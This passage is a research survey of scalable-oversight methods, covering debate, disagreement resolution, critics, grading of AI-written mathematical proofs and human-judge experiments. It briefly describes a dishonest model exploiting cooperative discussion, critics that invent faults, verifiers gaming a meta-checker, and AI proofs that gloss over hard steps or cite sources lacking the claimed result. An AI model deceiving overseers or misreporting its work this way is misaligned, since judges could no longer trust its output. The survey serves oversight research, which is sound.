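*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method, which keeps two systems but does not have them compete. It borrows from human mediation, where a mediator helps the parties settle a dispute themselves. Two expert models start with different answers. In each turn, each model identifies the premise or inference on which they differ (the crux), reconsiders its answer in light of the other's argument, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads the transcript and decides.

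Jiang and colleagues compared debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads separate arguments from two experts who never see each other's. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which one expert was right and the other wrong. The experts were AI models, with GPT-4o paired with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debates, neither expert could change its answer.

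| How the judge decides | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without help | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After double consultancy | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| By always following the stronger expert (no discussion) | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, but debate was a very weak baseline. Exactly one of the experts' two answers was right, so tossing a coin would score 50%, and the table shows that debate didn't help these judges do better than that. Disagreement resolution also did slightly worse than ignoring the discussion and always trusting whichever expert was better overall.

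The judge had little effect on the outcome in the new protocol. The experts agreed on about 98% of questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Given the protocol's accuracy, more than a third of the discussions must have ended with both experts agreeing on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". GPT-4o was especially prone to changing its answer. Half of its recorded changes were from wrong to right, but 36% were from right to wrong.

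The advantage over debate also depended on the models, averaging 21 points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 but only 4 for GPT-4o and Claude. In a further comparison using GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges by about 6 points, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. Judges who can follow an argument apparently benefit from hearing the objections.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow their instructions and reason reliably. They add that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model. But disagreement resolution seems more vulnerable, because a liar in a cooperative discussion can refuse to change its position and wait for its partner to give way, whereas debate gives the honest side a reason to keep attacking the lie. Their protocol looks better suited to honest models that make different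 mistakes than to a model its developer doesn't trust.

### Critics that only report faults

A developer can also train a critic to read a finished piece of work and report its faults, while no one defends the work. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critiques. Larger models were also better at criticising their own work.

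A critic that finds more flaws improves soundness, because people accept less faulty work. It reduces completeness when it persuades them to reject good work, and a critic rewarded simply for reporting faults has an incentive to invent them. In a debate, the author can answer a false objection, and the objector loses if the judge agrees with the author. With a standalone critic, the judge has to assess each objection without the author's reply.

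A critic can still read the whole argument and point to the one bad step, which is the part of debate that matters most when a single error can break the argument. Bob, the opposing debater in doubly-efficient debate, does much the same, as do proof graders trained for mathematics. As with a debate opponent, a critic's failure to object is reassuring only if the critic usually finds the flaws that exist.

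The table compares these methods with debate.

| Method | Who argues | What the judge must do | Main assumption | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two systems on opposite sides | Settle the last point in dispute and pick a winner | Refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and the opponent really looks for flaws | Experiments with people and with language models |
| Single-prover proof | One system, which records all its steps | Answer a few randomly chosen questions | The result survives a small share of wrong answers, or the answers follow a simple formula | None; theorems only |
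| Prover-verifier game | One model, trained in helpful and sneaky roles | Read one solution and accept or reject it | Training problems have known answers | Grade-school maths, with 75 people working to a time limit |
| Conversation as interactive proof | One system, which answers a person's questions | Choose checks and carry them out correctly | Known limits on false passes and on human error | Simulations between language models; no people |
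| Disagreement resolution | Two systems that may change their answers | Read the discussion and choose an answer | Both systems want the right answer | 620 multiple-choice questions, with language models as judges |
| Standalone critic | One system that reports faults; nobody replies | Decide whether each reported fault is real | The critic finds the faults that matter | People looking for flaws in summaries |

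## How are AI-written mathematical proofs checked today, and what does adversarial criticism add?

In 2026, mathematicians check AI-written proofs with Lean when a proof has a formal version and with expert referees when it doesn't. Other AI models help look for errors. OpenAI's releases of September and October 2026 applied all three checks to results that nobody had proved before. Debate before a human judge plays little part in how mathematicians check these proofs.

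### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. The official problem has four versions, A to D, and OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, the two in which a breakdown is possible.

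About 10,000 AI agents reached OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one behind those agents, then spent 17 hours translating the argument into Lean and checking it. OpenAI published both versions. Anyone can run the check on the Lean proof, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, so nobody has to take the company's word for the reasoning.

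People still have to check that the formal theorem matches the official problem, for instance that the Lean definitions of a smooth force and of finite energy match those in version C. This is much less work than reading the proof, but a mistake here would have the same effect as the rounded-division slip in the earlier example. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society called it a milestone in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved".

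A Lean check also doesn't establish that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had in fact found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In August 2026 OpenAI released ten more results, this time with Lean proofs. None had been peer reviewed. OpenAI's staff had helped to prepare and formalise them, and the company took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

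### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model wrote most of them. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science.

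More than half of OpenAI's main results have no formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% had a Lean version. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported a company representative as saying that OpenAI had published about 50% of the results without full verification. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and accepts that some of the unformalised results may contain errors.

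Errors appeared within a day. According to Retraction Watch's news round-up *‘Give this paper a good review’*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credited outside experts.

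Three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate, because few people can have read much of the collection in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. However, Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group confirmed them.

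Reading the manuscripts is slow work. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that if a stranger had emailed him some of them, he would probably have deleted them. When the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, the model called it a serious hallucination and advised against citing it without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). Whether or not the model was right, a general verdict like this is little help to a mathematician unless the critic also names a step that fails.

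### What expert referees found

The best evidence about unformalised AI proofs comes from First Proof, a series of tests run by mathematicians. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (2026), whose answers they had not yet made public. Anyone could attempt the questions, and there was no formal grading. According to the Harvard Department of Mathematics, the organisers soon found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet. Even a model's developer could misjudge its proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the company first thought its proof for Problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

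For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and recruited 30 experts to judge the results. One system failed to answer one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 proofs. Two or three referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it. They could rate it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it.

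A referee asked for minor rather than major revisions if they judged that a mathematician in the field could fix the proof's errors or gaps so reliably that nobody would need to review the corrections. A proof that needed only minor revisions counted as a pass. Seven of the ten problems had at least one proof that passed. No system made substantial progress on one of the other three, a problem in metric geometry.

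The referees often found that the AI systems wrote out the routine parts of a proof in great detail but hurried over the hardest step, sometimes saying that it followed from "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. A judge who spot-checked random lines of such a proof would mostly read the sound, routine ones, so a critic who looks for the weakest step would be much more useful.

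Among the other failures, one system tried to prove that the answer to a question was no when it was yes. Another proved a weaker theorem than the one in the problem. A line-by-line check might miss a proof of the wrong theorem, because every line could be correct. On Problem 3, in probability, a submission relied on a false lemma, and the referees rejected it after constructing an explicit counterexample.

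First Proof changed the scoring for its third batch, which it published on 14 October 2026. A wrong proof could now score below zero for correctness, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero. Admitting failure could therefore score better than leaving the referees to find it. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls Astra and several other models, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none, and all its submissions contained major errors.

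In *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a problem could count as solved even if its proof had small errors that were easy to correct. The paper warns against pooling the second and third batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. ProofCouncil's lead over Astra suggests that extra computation helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of criticism, because ProofCouncil cost about 50 times as much and used several models.

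Expert refereeing of this kind is hard to scale up. Mathematicians would have to write 1,444 reports to give each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts two. Many of those manuscripts also concern problems that no human has solved, whereas First Proof's organisers already had a human solution to each of their problems.

### How accurately do language models grade proofs?

If AI models could grade informal proofs as well as experts, the shortage of referees would matter much less, but early results were poor. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues had people grade AI solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then had o3-mini and Claude 3.7 grade the same solutions. The models gave credit for wrong or unjustified reasoning and inflated scores by a factor of up to 20.

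Later graders did better when they had more help. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Ma and colleagues collected expert marks for 435 AI solutions to 145 competition problems. Their best automatic grader combined several gradings by a strong model with access to a reference solution and a marking scheme. It differed from the experts by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. An average error of that size may be good enough for comparing two models, but it is less reassuring for a research proof, where the grader has to distinguish a complete argument from one with a fatal gap. Open problems also have no reference solution.

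Few research proofs come with expert reports. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a test from First Proof's second batch, leaving out one system whose proofs contained a large number of errors. The final set has 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct, in which referees identified 24 errors. The test measures precision, the share of reported errors that are real, and recall, the share of real errors that the grader reports. The graders could search the web, so the researchers blocked the First Proof website and checked which pages the graders visited, to keep them from looking up the referees' reports.

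Researchers can use this test to check whether a grader found the actual error, which matters more for debate than whether it gave the right mark. But the test has only three correct proofs, far too few to measure how often a grader would reject a correct proof. A single wrong rejection would make the measured rate 33%.

Developers also use models to grade their own systems, and those scores are hard to compare with referees' verdicts. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten problems in First Proof's second batch. Model verifiers accepted nine of its solutions as complete and passed a partial answer to Problem 3. Human referees had passed solutions to only seven of the problems across the four systems they examined. Ansatz may well be better than those systems, but without reports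 from experts, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from better proofs and how much from more lenient grading.

First Proof's reports suggest which errors a model grader is likely to miss. To catch a citation that doesn't support a claim, the grader has to find the cited paper and compare its theorem with the one in the proof. To object to a phrase like "by standard arguments", it has to determine whether such an argument exists. A grader trained on text similar to the proof-writing model's may accept the phrase as readily as that model did. A model is better suited to catching a false lemma with a small counterexample, because the counterexample is easy to check once found.

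### Checking the critic as well as the proof

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tackled the problem of critics that invent faults. Their training method is the closest large-scale relative of debate in mathematics, and Li and colleagues describe it as debate-like. One model writes a proof, a second lists the faults in it, and a further check asks whether those faults are real. Training proceeded roughly as follows:

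1. Experts scored a collection of AI-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details received 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof received 0.
2. A model called the verifier learned to read a proof, describe its faults and give a score. At first, its reward depended on how close its score was to the experts' score.
3. This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while describing faults that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second check, called meta-verification, which reads both the proof and the verifier's report. It judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then depended on this judgment too.
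4. A proof-writing model trained against the verifier. It also had to assess its own proof, and it earned more by admitting a fault than by presenting a flawed proof as complete.
5. As the proofs improved, they became harder to grade. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof and lowered the proof's score only when the second check confirmed enough of the reported faults. In the last rounds of training, these automatic scores replaced the experts' scores.

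The second check raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, on a scale from 0 to 1, without making the verifier's scores less accurate. The meta-verifier rated the reports, so the gain partly measures how well the verifier had learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly. The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it used a great deal of computation to write many candidate proofs, look for faults in them and revise them. It scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

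Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 proofs are flawed. A critic finds a real fault in 180 of the flawed proofs but also reports a false one in 240 of the 800 sound proofs, so only 43% of its objections are right. A second check of these objections confirms 90% of the real faults and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 162 real faults and 24 false ones, so 87% of the remaining objections are right. A mathematician now has 186 objections to read instead of 420. But the number of flawed proofs that get through rises from 20 to 38, because the second check dismisses 18 real faults and cannot add any the critic missed.

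DeepSeek's method has the same limit, because its second check examines only the faults that the verifier reports. In the automatic stage of training, if every run of the verifier missed an error in a proof, the proof would receive full marks and the models would learn from that mistaken score. Running the verifier many times helps if its misses are random, but much less if every run overlooks the same kind of error.

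In a debate before a human judge, a person would rule on the disputed step. DeepSeek's experts set the original standard and helped with early grading, but models made the later judgments. DeepSeek also rewarded its verifier for accurate scores and reports, whereas a debater is rewarded for defeating its opponent. The model that wrote the proof has no chance to answer an objection before the second check, so it can't point out that the critic has misread a definition.

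The results also come from competition problems, whose solutions are short enough for the verifier to read in full. These results are good evidence that criticism can help train a strong proof writer when there is some control on false criticism. They provide little evidence about very long arguments whose flaws neither side can find, or about whether a person could follow the dispute.

### A dispute over one lemma

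A simplified version of First Proof's Problem 3 shows how a human referee might use a debate about an informal proof. Each coin in a set lands heads with probability p and has a weight of zero or more. The weights add up to 1. For which values of p is there a probability of at least p that the coins landing heads have a total weight of at least p, whatever the individual weights? Mathematicians have some reason to suspect that this holds for every p up to 1/3, but they have proved it for only some of those values.

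Suppose an AI system submits a twelve-page proof that covers every p up to 1/3. Lemma 3 states that, for a given number of coins, the total is least likely to reach p when all the weights are equal. The stated justification is a standard inequality, with a citation to a paper. The other pages work through the equal-weight case carefully.

The opponent claims that Lemma 3 is false and gives a counterexample with three coins and p = 0.3.

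| Weights | When the total reaches 0.3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | At least one coin lands heads | 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 |
| 1, 0, 0 | The first coin lands heads | 0.3 |

According to the lemma, the first probability should be smaller. The defender might reply that the lemma was meant only for weights above zero. The opponent then changes the second row to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The two light coins can't reach 0.3 without the heavy one, so the probability is still 0.3.

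The referee can now rule against the proof after reading one lemma and a few lines of arithmetic, without knowing the cited inequality. This ruling assumes that the proof needs Lemma 3. If it doesn't, the defender should say so and show how the argument works without it. The counterexample doesn't disprove the theorem, because a probability of exactly 0.3 is allowed, so the debate should be about whether this proof establishes the theorem.

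Now suppose the defender repairs the lemma by claiming instead that the total is least likely to reach p when some of the coins share the weight equally and the others have none. This allows for a single coin with all the weight, so the counterexample no longer works, and the opponent may not have another. The opponent can still quote the theorem in the cited paper and point out that it differs from the lemma. The referee compares the two statements and, if they don't match, asks the defender for a proof.

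Something similar happened in the real exercise, where ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's submission for Problem 3 relied on a lemma that reduced the general problem to simpler cases. The referees found that the cited sources didn't contain the lemma. They added that a slightly weaker version would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open. An honest critic would object that nobody has justified such a step, and a referee can accept that objection without deciding whether the lemma is true.

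A referee who accepts the disputed lemma takes much more on trust than one who rejects it, because the only reason to accept the other eleven pages is that the opponent didn't challenge them. If the stakes justify it, the referee can ask for another debate with a different opponent, or also read the next most doubtful step.

Sometimes it is worth formalising only the disputed step. The original Lemma 3 is a good candidate because it involves only a finite list of weights and independent coin tosses. Three coins can land in only eight ways, so an AI system could probably write a formal disproof quickly. The repaired lemma is also short enough to state in Lean. A formal proof or disproof from either debater would settle whether the repaired lemma is true, but the question would stay open if neither managed to produce one.

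The referee would still have to compare the formal statement with the lemma as the proof uses it, checking whether it covers every p up to 1/3 and whether it uses "at least p" or "more than p". With three equal weights and p = 1/3, the probability is about 70% for "at least p" and about 26% for "more than p", because a single head gives a total of exactly 1/3. The referee would also need to check, in prose, that the lemma and the other steps together imply the theorem.

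Formalising a single step of a proof saves little work when just stating it requires a large body of recent theory. For example, First Proof's Problem 10 concerns von Neumann algebras, and its human proof relies on objects called small-at-infinity compactifications. If Lean's library lacks the necessary definitions, someone has to add and check them before stating the disputed lemma. An expert in the field might need less time to referee the step in prose.

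## Do debates help judges reach the right answer?

In experiments, debates have helped judges most when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same material as the debaters, as a referee does with a written proof, the results were mixed. In all but one of these experiments, the debaters were people or language models not trained to win debates, so a poor result may mean that the debaters argued badly rather than that debate cannot work.

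### Debates about stories

Much of the evidence, and most of the early evidence, comes from experiments using QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Most of its passages are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for the right answer to each question and for a tempting wrong one, with up to three short quotations per argument. They then gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, with the whole story on the screen.

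The workers rotated through three conditions. With only the story, they were right 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. With the story and quotations, they were right 72–74% of the time. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy slightly, to 68–72%. The workers saw two separate cases and no rebuttals. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of them said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

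In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments. They also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes for each decision. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also had both rounds of argument, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both experiments, judges could look for the answer themselves, and reading the arguments left them less time for the story.

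In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge had to answer a question about a story without being able to read it. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers, and the software marked their word-for-word quotes as genuine. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

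Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds rather than 4.0, and judges in debates saw only 3.5% of the story's text.

The scoring rule gives a stricter test of whether the exchange was worth the judge's time. A judge who ended with probability p on the right answer, after choosing to continue t times, scored

log₂ p − 0.05t

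A judge who said "50%" at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people but −1.24 in consultancies with people, so consultancy judges would have scored higher on average by saying "50%" at the start and stopping.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used and rarely responded to its opponent's points. It was also unconvincing as a consultant defending the wrong answer. Judges were still right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a human consultant defended the wrong answer. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time.

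Michael and colleagues infer that more skilful debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Their own evidence for this is thin, because they compared only GPT-4 with people, and they added the consultancies and the GPT-4 sessions partway through the project, after the mix of participants had changed.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence for the trend. Its judges also could not see the stories, but language models did all the arguing. The researchers made a model more persuasive without training it by having it write up to 16 versions of each argument and using another model to pick the one most likely to win. As the number of versions grew, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

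With the most persuasive debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Khan and colleagues chose the 21 judges from 30 recruits based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. Language models were right less often as judges, at 76% after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no help.

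### What the hidden story explains

A judge who cannot see the story starts with almost no information, so any relevant quotation helps. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%. The improvement from 60% to 88% in the later experiment therefore came both from learning what was in the story and from hearing each side challenge the other.

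Comparing debate with consultancy partly separates these effects, because a consultant can quote the story too. Human consultants quoted slightly more text per round than human debaters, but a consultant could leave out the passage that mattered. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy to judges failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could supply the missing passage, so the opponent did contribute something, at least on questions that a quotation can settle.

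Comparing debate with consultancy favours debate, because a consultancy judge hears only one side, and the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people's habits of judgment affect scalable oversight, notes that other researchers have criticised consultancy as a benchmark for this reason. Double consultancy is a fairer test, because the judge reads a case for each answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports an experiment in which judges answered questions about stories they could not read, with help from trained debaters. On the harder questions, judges were right 65.7% of the time after debate, 62.0% after double consultancy and 56.7% after single consultancy. More than half of debate's lead over single consultancy therefore came from hearing both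 sides, without any exchange between them.

Hiding the story from the judge resembles some real situations. An AI system may have searched a million documents that its user will never read, and the user can check a quotation from one of them. But a stronger reasoner has a different kind of advantage. A mathematician refereeing an AI-written proof can see every line and still not know whether line 40 follows from line 39, and quoting line 39 won't help. The stories are also short enough that a judge could read one within an hour and would hardly need the debate.

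Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied gaps in ability more directly in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They had weaker language models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic, questions about images, and questions about stories hidden from the judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the experimenters randomly assigned the answer the consultant argued for.

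The more important comparison is with a judge who answers the question alone, and debate did not consistently beat this when nothing was hidden from the judge. According to a later summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is partly because developers train these models to answer questions directly and judging a debate is unfamiliar to them.

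### When the judge can see the answer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps if no information is hidden from the judge. A model called the proposer wrote an answer and argued for it. A critic, using the same model, said whether it agreed and why, and both could then reply. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than ordinary consultancy, where a model can be assigned a wrong answer to defend.

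The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, the average of one score for right answers and one for wrong answers, each combining precision and recall. Macro-F1 penalises a judge that approves everything. If 70% of the answers are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

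The experiment used five pairs of models, and debate helped in three of them:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
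| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic. This agrees with the earlier calculation for the 1,024-step proof, where a judge learned little from an opponent that often missed flaws.

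In the successful pairs, the judges usually worked through the problem themselves and checked what the critic said. But a critic can also make a judge less careful. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. When there was a critic, it summarised the disagreement instead of checking who was right.

Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. In the successful pairs, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely raised its rejection rate for right ones. This is encouraging for using the judge's verdicts as rewards. However, the critic was free to agree with the proposer and was not told to attack sound answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about a critic that is trying to mislead.

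Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so the critic's advantage may partly be a proxy for general ability.

Replies between the proposer and the critic rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairs, a judge who read only the critic's first message reached the same verdict as after the full debate on 94–99% of the questions. A single good objection may be enough for problems of this size. Irving has also observed that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, which could also explain the result. If he is right, experiments with current models cannot show whether long exchanges would help.

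### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges of medical or political claims often have a strong opinion before the debate begins, unlike the judges in the hidden-story experiments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate or consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

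Consultancy lowered accuracy most among people who started with mainstream beliefs. Their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant argued against what they already thought. Debate raised accuracy among people with mainstream beliefs from 64.2% to 71.1%.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026) also found that an unopposed model can persuade people of falsehoods. In its experiments, people discussed a question with a language model. When they were unsure of the answer, the model was equally persuasive whether it argued for the truth or for a falsehood. False arguments were less persuasive only with people who were already confident of the truth. The experiments did not test debate, but they suggest that judges who most need help are as easily persuaded by a false argument as by a true one when they hear only one side.

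Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have weak opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In this example, the debater defending the truth pointed to Concorde, while its opponent argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

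The study included 507 people across five conditions, but its main result comes from 92 people who each read one debate and decided alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and the gain remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

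These samples are small, so the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. By a standard calculation, a result of 57.6% from 92 people is compatible with a true accuracy from about 47% to 68%, so the judges may have ended up no better than chance. The two groups also started ten points apart, which left the debate judges with more mistakes to correct.

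The people who changed their minds provide stronger evidence:

| | Started wrong and switched to the right answer | Started right and switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultants changed more minds, but almost equally in both directions. Debates mostly changed them for the better.

The overall figure of 57.6% also depends on how Carro and colleagues chose their judges. They first asked each person a general question, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They wanted about half the judges to have answered incorrectly, so where the groups were uneven they removed responses at random from the larger one. Judges who had answered correctly chose the true statement 61.7% of the time before the debate and 70.2% after it. Those who had answered incorrectly improved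 from 20.0% to 44.4%, still choosing the false statement more often than not. If nine in ten judges had answered the general question correctly, the same rates would imply an overall rise from about 58% to 68%, a gain of 10 points instead of 16.

Balancing the groups was reasonable because it let the researchers test whether debates mislead people who start out right as well as whether they correct people who start out wrong. But it also means that 57.6% is not an estimate of how accurate ordinary judges would be.

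Scores were much higher on hidden stories, probably in large part because quotations were certified. In the supersonic debate, a judge who had never heard of Concorde had only one debater's word that it existed. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, although a real judge could settle many of these disputes in a minute online.

### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the second being the highest final accuracy for human judges in the study.

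The researchers formed these groups afterwards from answers they had already collected, so voting was not a separate experiment. Most of the gain also came from the debates, since individual members improved by about 13 points and the groups' majority votes by 19. Weighting votes by confidence produced the right answer in 47 groups instead of 45. Voting also can't correct a mistake that the group shares, a problem that the theory of juries deals with. Where most members had started with the wrong general belief, the majority was still wrong more than half the time after the debate.

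In another condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. Their confidence kept rising during the discussion, from 66 to 71. A further 105 people each discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite statements. Their accuracy was 50.5% before the debate, 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion, but neither increase was statistically significant. These results give little reason to make judges talk to each other before they vote.

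### Language models as judges

Developers could afford very few debates if people had to judge them all. Model judges are cheap, but Carro and colleagues found that debate helped them much less reliably than it helped people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of a statistically significant drop, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models barely changed.

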